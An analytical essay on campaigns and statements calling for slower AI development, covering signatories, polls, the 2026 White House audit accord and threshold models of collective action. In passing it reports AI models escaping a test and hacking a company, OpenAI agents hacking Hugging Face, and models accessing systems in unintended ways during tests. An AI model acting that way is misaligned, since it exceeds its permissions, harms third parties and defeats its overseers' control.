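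By September the debate had moved from having the option to slow AI development to actually slowing it. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down and that the other big developers backed him. Trump rejected the idea. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also did not want to give up America's lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Kitson's *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (2026) reports that he still opposed a slowdown after having dinner with Amodei two weeks later. But on 29 September he and several company heads signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls, which Rugaber, Weissert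 and Kinnard describe in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Trump was refusing to slow AI development, which the signers had not requested in July. A president who opposes slowing down now could still agree to prepare for an emergency. But once the most prominent signer was calling for an actual slowdown, the smaller request was harder to present as separate.

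Congress moved slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in mid-September no vote was scheduled on any of three Senate bills, introduced or planned: a kill-switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy, a safety bill from his colleague Josh Hawley and Sanders's ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while Trump opposed regulation.

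Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that in late November there was still no law and committees were fighting over which should lead. By then, the House bill's sponsors, one from each party, had released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The office could give the government more of the expertise needed to pace AI development, but the signers had asked for an international effort, which one country's commerce department cannot supply alone.

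## Four other texts of 2025 and 2026 and how they set their asks

The employees who signed the pacing statement asked one government to help prepare for a slowdown that the world might never need. Ten months earlier, on 22 September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly's annual session. Its signers want all governments to reach an agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers define these as bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances.

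### A deadline for rules that nobody had written

The call sets the date but does not specify the red lines. The organisers list ten examples on their website, including keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding AI systems to pose as humans. They say that they are not campaigning for any particular ban and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

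Some of these bans would require far bigger changes than others. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in 2024 that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, so a treaty confirming this would change little for either country. The organisers also suggest banning AI that can significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. A strict version could stop frontier AI companies from automating their research, while a loose one would allow it once a manager had authorised the whole project. Someone who wanted only the nuclear ban could sign the same call as someone who wanted all ten.

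The dangers listed in the call include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, but not extinction. Over 200 well-known people and 50 organisations signed it at first, and those numbers have since grown to more than 300 and 90. The signers include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed, as did Z.ai, a Chinese company that trains large language models. Unlike the pacing statement, the call therefore has support from AI developers in both of the countries that lead the field.

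The organisers also count 11 former heads of state and ministers among the signers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. These former officials know how governments reach agreements, but they no longer run a government that could join one.

The signers asked for red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest only that, by then, the General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing countries could open talks on a binding treaty. These were sensible goals, because fifteen months is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections. But someone who read only the call would expect the negotiations to be over by then.

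The organisers say they have worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. The same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging but weak evidence that governments could agree. People who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them already, and it is much easier to agree that losing control of AI is unacceptable than to agree which systems are too risky to build.

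Besides the declaration by 22 countries on human control of AI, governments took some related steps in the autumn of 2026. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Framework conventions usually set out general principles and leave the detailed rules for later. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report.

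None of these steps is an agreement on red lines, and President Trump said soon afterwards that he had not wanted to do much with China "because we're leading". With less than four weeks of the year left, an enforceable agreement that includes the United States looks very unlikely by the deadline.

The organisers point out that smaller countries concluded the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers. That precedent is less helpful for AI. A country that gave up its landmines made its own fields safer whatever the large powers did, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few of the companies that train the most capable models. Its members could still refuse to let those companies sell to them.

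The fixed date will at least make the outcome easy to judge. If the call had not mentioned enforcement, governments could have claimed success by pointing to old promises, such as the one about nuclear weapons.

### A long list that organisations endorsed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Published in March, it makes a long list of demands meant to keep humans in charge of AI. Its website displays the logos of 42 organisations that endorse it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Several groups that had already campaigned for a pause or a ban also endorse it, among them PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute.

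The declaration seems to be evidence against Dan Hendrycks's view that a long list of measures puts off signers, since few texts about AI have brought together such different groups. But organisations sign on different terms from individuals.

Unions and campaign groups are used to holding positions on dozens of policies. They have staff who can read a long text closely, and they can often ask for changes before they agree. They can also bargain, so adding an item can add a supporter. For example, a teachers' union may accept a safety group's demand about superintelligence if the safety group accepts the union's demand about schools. A professor who signs alone has nobody to trade with, so each new item mainly gives her another possible reason to refuse. She also has to defend every item under her own name, whereas an organisation's spokesperson can explain that the members care most about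 two or three.

A short list can also attract organisations. The red lines call is much shorter, and more than twice as many organisations have signed it. The two sets of signatories are hard to compare, because the call is international and its supporters include many small AI safety groups. No major trade union has signed it, though. Unions may need a text to cover work before they can justify endorsing it to their members.

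The size of an endorsing organization's membership is a poor measure of support, because a union's leaders can endorse a text without asking the members. Having varied endorsers also doesn't address Hendrycks's other worry, that a long list of demands dilutes the message. Politicians could read the whole extinction statement aloud, but they would have to pick a few demands from the declaration, and might well leave out the ones that mattered most to the safety groups.

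Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the 42 organisations, has since joined a law firm in filing a class action against OpenAI in California over the hacking of Hugging Face, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The group's normal work is bringing such cases, so the declaration probably did not prompt this one. But the case illustrates an advantage of recruiting organisations, which have lawyers, lobbyists and members and can pursue their own part of a list of asks without waiting for the other endorsers.

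### Twenty-four words for a mass audience

In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a two-sentence statement that the public can sign. Signers state that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it, and join "a chorus of experts" in calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The text demands much more than the 2023 extinction statement, which the Center also backed, but at 24 words it is only two words longer.

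The drafters kept the text short partly by leaving out extinction. Signers need only believe that control of AI is falling behind, which is a weaker belief than signers needed in 2023, but they want governments to slow an entire industry. According to the campaign's page, the United States, China and other major countries must agree.

The text doesn't specify how large the slowdown should be or how long it should last. The page goes further, proposing that governments track and guard AI chips much as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and that an international watchdog check compliance. It also supports the superintelligence statement. Signers do not formally endorse any of this, but lawmakers who receive their names may reasonably assume they do.

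The Center could ask for more partly because company heads had changed their position. In 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei probably would not have signed a statement demanding a slowdown. By mid-September 2026 the heads of the four leading companies had publicly called for one, and Team Human quotes these calls to support its case. The 2023 statement had also shown that many experts were worried, so the new campaign could try to show politicians that ordinary people were worried too.

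To reach them, Team Human recruited people who make popular online videos. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. The campaign advertises a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, about a quarter of them Rober's. This figure measures the audience, not signatures. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and most subscribers may never hear about the statement.

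The creators give different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines mentions the AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company in July. Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. A slowdown might reduce the environmental impact of new data centres, but it would do little about misinformation made with tools that are already available. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made much the same criticism of the pause letter.

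The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The form asks for a postal code so that the campaign can send each signature to the signer's own representative. This is a sensible use of a public petition, because a member of Congress has more reason to care about 500 names from her district than about a much larger worldwide total. It is less helpful for signers in countries such as Brazil or Japan, whom the form also accepts, because they cannot vote for anyone in Washington or Brussels.

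### What six companies promised to do themselves

The six executives who signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 have something to carry out afterwards, unlike a YouTuber who signs the Team Human statement. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump also signed it. The six included no one from Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop large AI models.

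*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, with four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in areas such as biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

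Signers did not have to believe much about the dangers of AI. Amodei had called for a slowdown that month and Trump had rejected it, but both could sign. Almost all of what the accord asks is in the promises signers make. It demands nothing of anyone outside the group, though it says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later.

The promises had no dates at first. On 3 December, a government task force and the companies agreed on the first dates, which make some of the promises easier to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

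| Promise | First date | What outsiders could check | What would be hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company announces a plan | Whether its internal standards are strict enough |
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists | Whether managers listen to it |
| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whom the company hires, if it gives the name | What the auditor may see and report |
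| Board committee | 31 January 2027 | Whether it has met, if the company discloses this | What it heard and what it ordered |

Even these dates are less firm than they look. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor may start work with little to measure the company against. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

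The accord does not define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but her criticism is correct, and anyone can confirm it by checking the accord for a definition.

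The companies said they would work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all done something like this during tests that summer. Of all the promises, this is the one whose failure would be easiest to see, because the victim may notice and the public may hear about it, whatever the auditor concluded. But the companies promised only to work towards preventing such attacks, so another one would not prove that a company had broken its promise.

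The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports that he also told reporters it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine models because they are so complex. The accord nonetheless relies on outside auditors. Zuckerberg described it as "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in companies policing themselves.

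Companies can choose promises that they find easy to keep. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. A demand on others doesn't have to be easy for the signers to carry out, so the signers of the pause letter could ask for a halt to the most advanced training runs in the world. The executives promised audits, although they could have promised a halt themselves.

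But it is easier to hold people to a promise they made themselves than to a call for others to act. No professor who signed the pause letter had to answer for the companies' failure to pause. If Meta has no auditor on 1 January 2027, Zuckerberg will have broken a commitment he signed in front of the president and his main competitors. The accord resembles the Chinese pledges against footbinding in this respect, though hiring an auditor costs a technology company very little.

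The six companies also signed together, so none had to accept audits that its main American rivals had not accepted. The pause letter gave companies no such assurance, and although the accord did so for some fairly undemanding measures, nobody has yet done so for a slowdown. On the day of the signing, Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its own progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. Such pacing is much closer than an audit to what the pause letter asked of him, but the accord does not require OpenAI to continue it.

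## How the same people and the same public responded to small and large asks

Sam Altman did not sign the pause letter in 2023, but by September 2026 he was talking about pacing OpenAI's own progress. Comparing the number of signatories on two statements shows little about a change like his, because the lists contain different people. It is more useful to follow individuals from one statement to the next, and then to look at how the public answered polls about similar demands.

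### Ten people and four statements

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the pacing statement, so half of the people in this table were ineligible. "Not at launch" means that a person's name was not on the list when it was published, whether or not the organisers had asked them to sign.

| Person | Job in March 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing statement |
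|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor in Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple, no longer running it | Yes | Not at launch | Yes | Not eligible |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher at Google | No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
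| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Yes | Not at launch | No | Not at launch |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | No | Yes | No | Not at launch |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | No | Yes | No | Not at launch |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | No | Not at launch | No | Not at launch |

Seven of the ten signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. Meyer noticed on the day the statement was released that Musk and Wozniak were missing. Five of the ten signed the pause letter, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause*, and five signed the superintelligence statement, according to the Future of Life Institute.

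Four people are in both of those groups of five. The other two are Musk, who signed only the pause letter, and Hinton, who signed only the superintelligence statement. Each signed a large demand when he had no leading AI company to consider. In March 2023, Musk had barely started xAI, while Hinton still worked for Google. By October 2025, Hinton had been gone from Google for more than two years, and Musk was running a frontier AI company that would have had to obey the prohibition.

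Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also fit this pattern, since none of them signed either text that would have restricted their own companies. Amodei signed the pacing statement, but its request was directed at the US government and did not require Anthropic to slow down. Musk and Mostaque were the only company heads in the table who signed the pause letter, which would hardly have affected their companies.

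Bengio and Russell signed every statement they could, from a sentence about priorities to a call for a prohibition. Their signatures on the pause letter are unsurprising, since the Future of Life Institute had consulted both of them on it. But they also signed the superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition with no end date.

Some people who signed statements with large asks did not sign those with smaller ones. Wozniak signed the two with the largest demands but was not listed as a signer of the one-sentence statement, which contained almost no demand. The Center may never have approached him, or, like Ramón Brena, he may have doubted that AI could cause extinction.

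Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter partly because he thought it asked for too little and understated the danger. Yet he signed the Center's sentence, which asked for even less but did warn of extinction. He seems to have cared more about the belief he was endorsing than about the demand.

The Center's list also includes Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with most of it, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who thought AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. She could sign the extinction statement without giving up that view.

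### Changes in jobs and in AI

Other signers besides Hinton also changed jobs between texts. At least nine of the first 20 people on the pacing list had also signed the extinction statement, and four of those nine had changed employer in between. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan were Berkeley professors in 2023 and vice-presidents at Meta and Google in 2026. John Schulman and Jan Leike had both left OpenAI, Schulman for Thinking Machines and Leike for Anthropic. Song took little professional risk by signing as a professor, but when she signed as a vice-president at Meta, the head of her company was complaining about other labs' talk of doom.

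Victoria Krakovna's case allows a better comparison because she stayed at the same company. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind in spring 2023, signed both of that year's texts, while Hassabis, who ran the company, signed only the extinction statement. She is also on akrolsmir's copy of the pacing list. She and Hassabis were looking at the same AI systems, but only he could have ordered a pause. However, Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so she was far more likely than most of her colleagues to sign its letter.

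Both AI and what company heads were prepared to say about it changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published remarkably similar, detailed policy proposals within five weeks in summer 2026. Altman and Musk both praised Hassabis's proposal. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems.

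After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

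An executive who rejected a pause in 2023 and accepted a slowdown in 2026 may have changed his mind about the danger rather than about how much a statement should ask for. The pause letter and the extinction statement are therefore the best pair to compare. They came out ten weeks apart, GPT-4 was the leading model throughout, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept the same jobs.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because any of the three might have refused to sign the pause letter over its account of the dangers or its governance measures rather than the pause itself.

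### What Americans told pollsters in 2023

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked the public about a pause. It used answers from 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who sign up to such a site are not typical of the country, so the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used census and other data to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered.

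*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023) reports an early June survey that used the same method to test the extinction statement on 2,407 adults. The April poll had also included a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who was neutral or did not know.

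| Question | For | Against | Neutral or don't know | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research (April) | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| Extinction statement (June) | 58% | 22% | 20% | 73% |
| Federal agency to regulate AI (April) | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |

A pause was slightly less popular than the extinction statement, but the agency was more popular than either, even though a permanent regulator is a much larger demand than a sentence about priorities. Public support evidently did not fall each time the demand grew. The agency was also a familiar idea, since most Americans already rely on the Food and Drug Administration.

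Even the small gap in support between the pause and the extinction statement may not come from the size of the ask. When Rethink Priorities asked about the pause, it mentioned that some technology leaders opposed the idea. Elsey and Moss asked people for their reaction to the extinction statement without mentioning any opposition. Mentioning it might have lowered support for the statement by a few points as well.

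The polling company YouGov had found more support for a six-month pause at the beginning of April, with 69% in favour. It first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared profound risks to society, without mentioning anyone who disagreed. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, and this wording gave them only a reason to say yes. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and then gave the opposing view.

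One-sided wording probably does not explain the whole 18-point difference. In another YouGov poll that spring, support for a pause ranged from 58% to 61% across three versions of the question, and was 60% in the version that included a short opposing statement. Rethink Priorities also let people say they were neutral, and a fifth did. Some of them might have chosen a side without that option.

Few of the people who supported these measures worried much about AI. In April, 72% said they worried little or not at all about its negative effects in their daily lives. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a much more alarming poll, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. People can easily agree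 with such a claim when a pollster reads it to them and still rank AI below several other dangers.

In June the public's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 26%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. Half of the public would give a figure below about 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. Elsey and Moss warned that people who answer in percentages may not have a clear idea of what their numbers imply.

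The April poll also tested whether people were hiding their fears. About 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, but when asked how many other Americans believed this, people guessed 18% on average. The public thus overestimated how many people expected extinction soon, whereas researchers before the extinction statement had apparently underestimated how many colleagues shared their concern. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit the belief, or they may have guessed badly. Either way, the silence that the Center wanted to break seems to have been more of a problem among experts than among the public.

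### Why some people rejected even the small ask

Rethink Priorities then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans to explain their opinion of the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 who disagreed with it. One person could give several reasons:

- 36% said that other problems mattered more, often climate change.
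- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8% expected people to stay in control of AI, and the same share mentioned its benefits.
- 5% thought that AI was incapable of doing such harm, often because it has no feelings.

Hardly any of this is about the request itself. Many people objected that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was exaggerated, but it had persuaded Bruce Schneier to sign. The organisers could have left it out without changing the request, which might have won over some of the public but lost Schneier's signature.

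Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). This fits the June poll, in which the youngest adults opposed the statement most. Their objection might have been weaker if the statement had also mentioned climate change.

Several of those who disagreed still wanted someone to monitor AI carefully or to stop governments from using it against their own people, so they might well have supported a regulator. For them, the statement with the smallest demand was harder to accept than a concrete policy, because accepting it meant first agreeing about extinction.

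The sample was small, and the researchers did not adjust it to match the population. People are also bad at knowing why they hold an opinion. Someone who dislikes alarming predictions may write that climate change is more urgent because that is the first respectable reason that comes to mind.

### Polls on slowing or prohibiting AI in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Gallup polled about 3,100 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want a result so strongly in favour of caution. But the question combined AI safety with data security,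 which is popular in its own right, and did not specify how much slower development would be.

The Future of Life Institute paid for a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn and used it to support the superintelligence statement. In the survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development.

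This figure needs more caution than Gallup's because the institute was campaigning for a prohibition and chose the questions. The 64% also combines people who want to wait with people who never want the technology. The phrase "proven safe" appeals to nearly everyone, and some people who chose that answer may have expected the proof soon.

Neither result is strictly comparable with those of 2023, since the questions and pollsters were different. Still, there is no sign that public support fell as the proposals became more drastic. Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and company heads called for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed since.

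### Company heads and the public compared

In the spring of 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all supported the extinction statement, but none supported a pause. Among the public, 58% supported the statement and 51% supported a pause. The figures for the two groups measure very different things, so the larger drop among company leaders may not mean that the size of the ask affected their support more.

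The executives had to sign publicly, while respondents in the June poll answered anonymously and didn't have to defend their answers to an employer or a journalist. Respondents spent about four minutes on the survey and received 60 pence. If Rethink Priorities had asked them to sign the pause letter under their own names, presumably many fewer than 51% would have done so. Nobody has polled company heads anonymously, so their private opinion of a pause in 2023 is unknown.

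The executives were also being asked to stop their own work. Most people in the polls would have given up nothing they could notice, because they had never used the models that a pause would have prevented. A closer equivalent would be asking the public whether they would accept a smaller pension or a longer wait for a new cancer drug to slow AI down. Gallup came slightly closer to this by mentioning slower development.

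Bengio and Russell signed publicly, as the executives did, but they did not run frontier AI companies, and they supported both the large demands and the small one. This suggests that the executives were deterred less by publicity than by what a pause would have meant for their companies. However, two professors who had advised on the letter are a very small sample, and many other academics refused to sign it.

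The April poll contains a hint that the public would also resist a demand to give up something they valued. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. 48% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse.

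## A model of how the size of the ask changes who joins

Unlike people answering a poll, people deciding whether to sign a public statement often know who has already signed, and may decide differently because of it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of decisions like this, with riots as his main example. It suggests why one statement might lose a handful of signers by asking for slightly more, while another might lose nearly all of them.

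### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called an instigator, will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80% waits until most of the crowd is rioting.

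The model applies to any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. Granovetter's other examples include strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture. The model also fits signing a statement, because a researcher who fears ridicule has less reason to worry as more people sign, much as a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a big crowd.

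Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds differ by one person, but newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

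Granovetter therefore warned against inferring people's attitudes from what a crowd does. The same caution applies to signature lists, because a statement with one signer and a statement with a hundred may have gone to people with almost identical opinions.

Luck also matters. Granovetter imagined a city where exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew random crowds of 100 from it. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of these crowds produce no rioters or only one. An organiser who sent the same text to two random groups of researchers could likewise see one launch succeed and the other fail.

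Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes a group less sensitive to gaps in people's thresholds. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join on impulse after seeing only that rioter, and everyone else would then follow.

### What happens when the ask grows

Granovetter's model has no variable for the size of a request. But he stressed that a person's threshold depends on the situation and can differ from one riot to the next. A natural extension is that a larger ask increases the downsides of joining, so people want more others to have joined before they do. In the simplest version, a larger ask raises everyone's threshold by the same amount.

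Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that about two thirds of people have a threshold within 0.2 of the average. Suppose also that the average is 0.30 for a modest ask and 0.40 for a larger one. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrative and do not describe any real statement.

Call the share of people who have signed after a given round r(t), and the share whose threshold is x or lower F(x). In the next round everyone whose threshold has been reached signs, so:

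r(t+1) = F(r(t))

For a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation 0.2, F(x) = Φ((x − m) / 0.2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its average.

At the start nobody has signed, so only people with thresholds of zero or less sign. With the larger ask, zero is two standard deviations below the average, so only 2.3% of people sign at first. Their signatures bring in everyone with a threshold of up to 2.3%, which raises the total to 3.0%. Two rounds later it reaches 3.3% and stops, because only 3.3% of people have a threshold of 3.3% or less. With the modest ask, zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so 6.7% sign at first, which is enough to keep the process going.

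| Round | Signed, average threshold 0.30 (illustration) | Signed, average threshold 0.40 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 80.3% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 3.3% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 3.3% |

Most of the difference comes from a very small part of the range. Participation stalls at about 8% when the average threshold is 0.36, but climbs to almost everyone when it is 0.35. An organiser whose text keeps the average threshold well below that point could add another demand and lose hardly anyone. If the threshold is just below it, the same addition could ruin the campaign without warning.

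The spread of thresholds matters as much as the average. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to six. Just above 12.2, the number of rioters jumped to nearly 100, then declined slowly as the standard deviation kept rising. He could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

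The larger ask in the table behaves the same way. If its standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 0.2, participation would end at about 99%, because a more varied group has more people who will sign early. This is a reason to show a demanding text to a varied audience, even if most of them are no keener on it than the organisers' usual supporters.

Some people care less about whether others sign too than about whether their own signature would change anything. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997) models a case of this kind in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, a review of a book about the East German protests of 1989. In her example, ten people can overturn a regime if at least three of them take part. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. A person's action decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine also act,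 so she takes part if the chance of that is greater than her cost.

People's behaviour matches what others expect of them in three cases: nobody takes part, each person takes part with a probability of 3.6%, or each takes part with a probability of 28%. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody takes part, because one person cannot succeed alone. In the 28% case, the revolt succeeds a little more than half the time.

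Lohmann did not vary the costs, but the effect of a larger ask is easy to calculate. If p is the probability that a given person takes part, her original example requires 36p²(1 − p)⁷ = p. Doubling everyone's cost changes the right-hand side to 2p. The only solution is then p = 0, so nobody takes part, whatever they expect of the others. Here too, a larger ask can end participation instead of reducing it gradually.

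The two models make different predictions about long lists. In Granovetter's model, people find it easier to join a riot as the crowd grows, but in Lohmann's, people have no reason to protest once they expect more than enough others to turn up. A list of thirty thousand names probably has both effects, making it safer to sign but harder to believe that another signature matters.

### Asks that are too small

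Both calculations assume that nobody objects to a smaller ask, but some people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. A person who thinks the danger is extreme may feel that a mild text misrepresents her views, or that officials could comply with it without doing anything useful.

Suppose that asks range in size from 0 to 10. Of 100 people, 60 will accept any size from 0 to 3, and 25 will accept any size from 0 to 7. The other 15 want something stronger and will accept only sizes from 4 to 10. The table compares three possible texts, and all its figures are illustrative.

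| Size of ask | Signers | Signers × size | Signers squared × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 + 25 = 85 | 170 | 14,450 |
| 5 | 25 + 15 = 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| 9 | 15 | 135 | 2,025 |

The last two columns are guesses at how much influence each text would have. If every signer adds the same amount, the ask of size 5 has the most influence. If twice as many signers have four times the influence, perhaps because each new name also makes the others look less eccentric, the ask of size 2 has the most by a wide margin.

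Influence could also grow more slowly than the number of signers. A minister who has seen 15 eminent names may learn little from another 25. If influence grows with the square root of the number of signers, the scores are about 18, 32 and 35, and the ask of size 9 scores highest.

The best ask therefore depends on how influence grows with the number of signatories, which nobody has measured for the AI statements. Rishi Sunak gave one hint when he justified acting on the extinction statement. He mentioned that the biggest developers were among those giving the warning, so a few particular signatures may have mattered more to him than the total.

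An organiser could have asked this group for more in each of these three texts without losing any signers. The 85 people who sign the ask of size 2 would all have signed one of size 3, the 40 would have accepted size 7, and the 15 would have accepted size 10. Sizes 3, 7 and 10 are on the Pareto frontier, where Zvi Mowshowitz placed the pacing statement. An organiser who does not know people's limits can easily ask for too little, or slightly too much. Moving from 3 to 4 in this group loses 60 signers and gains 15.

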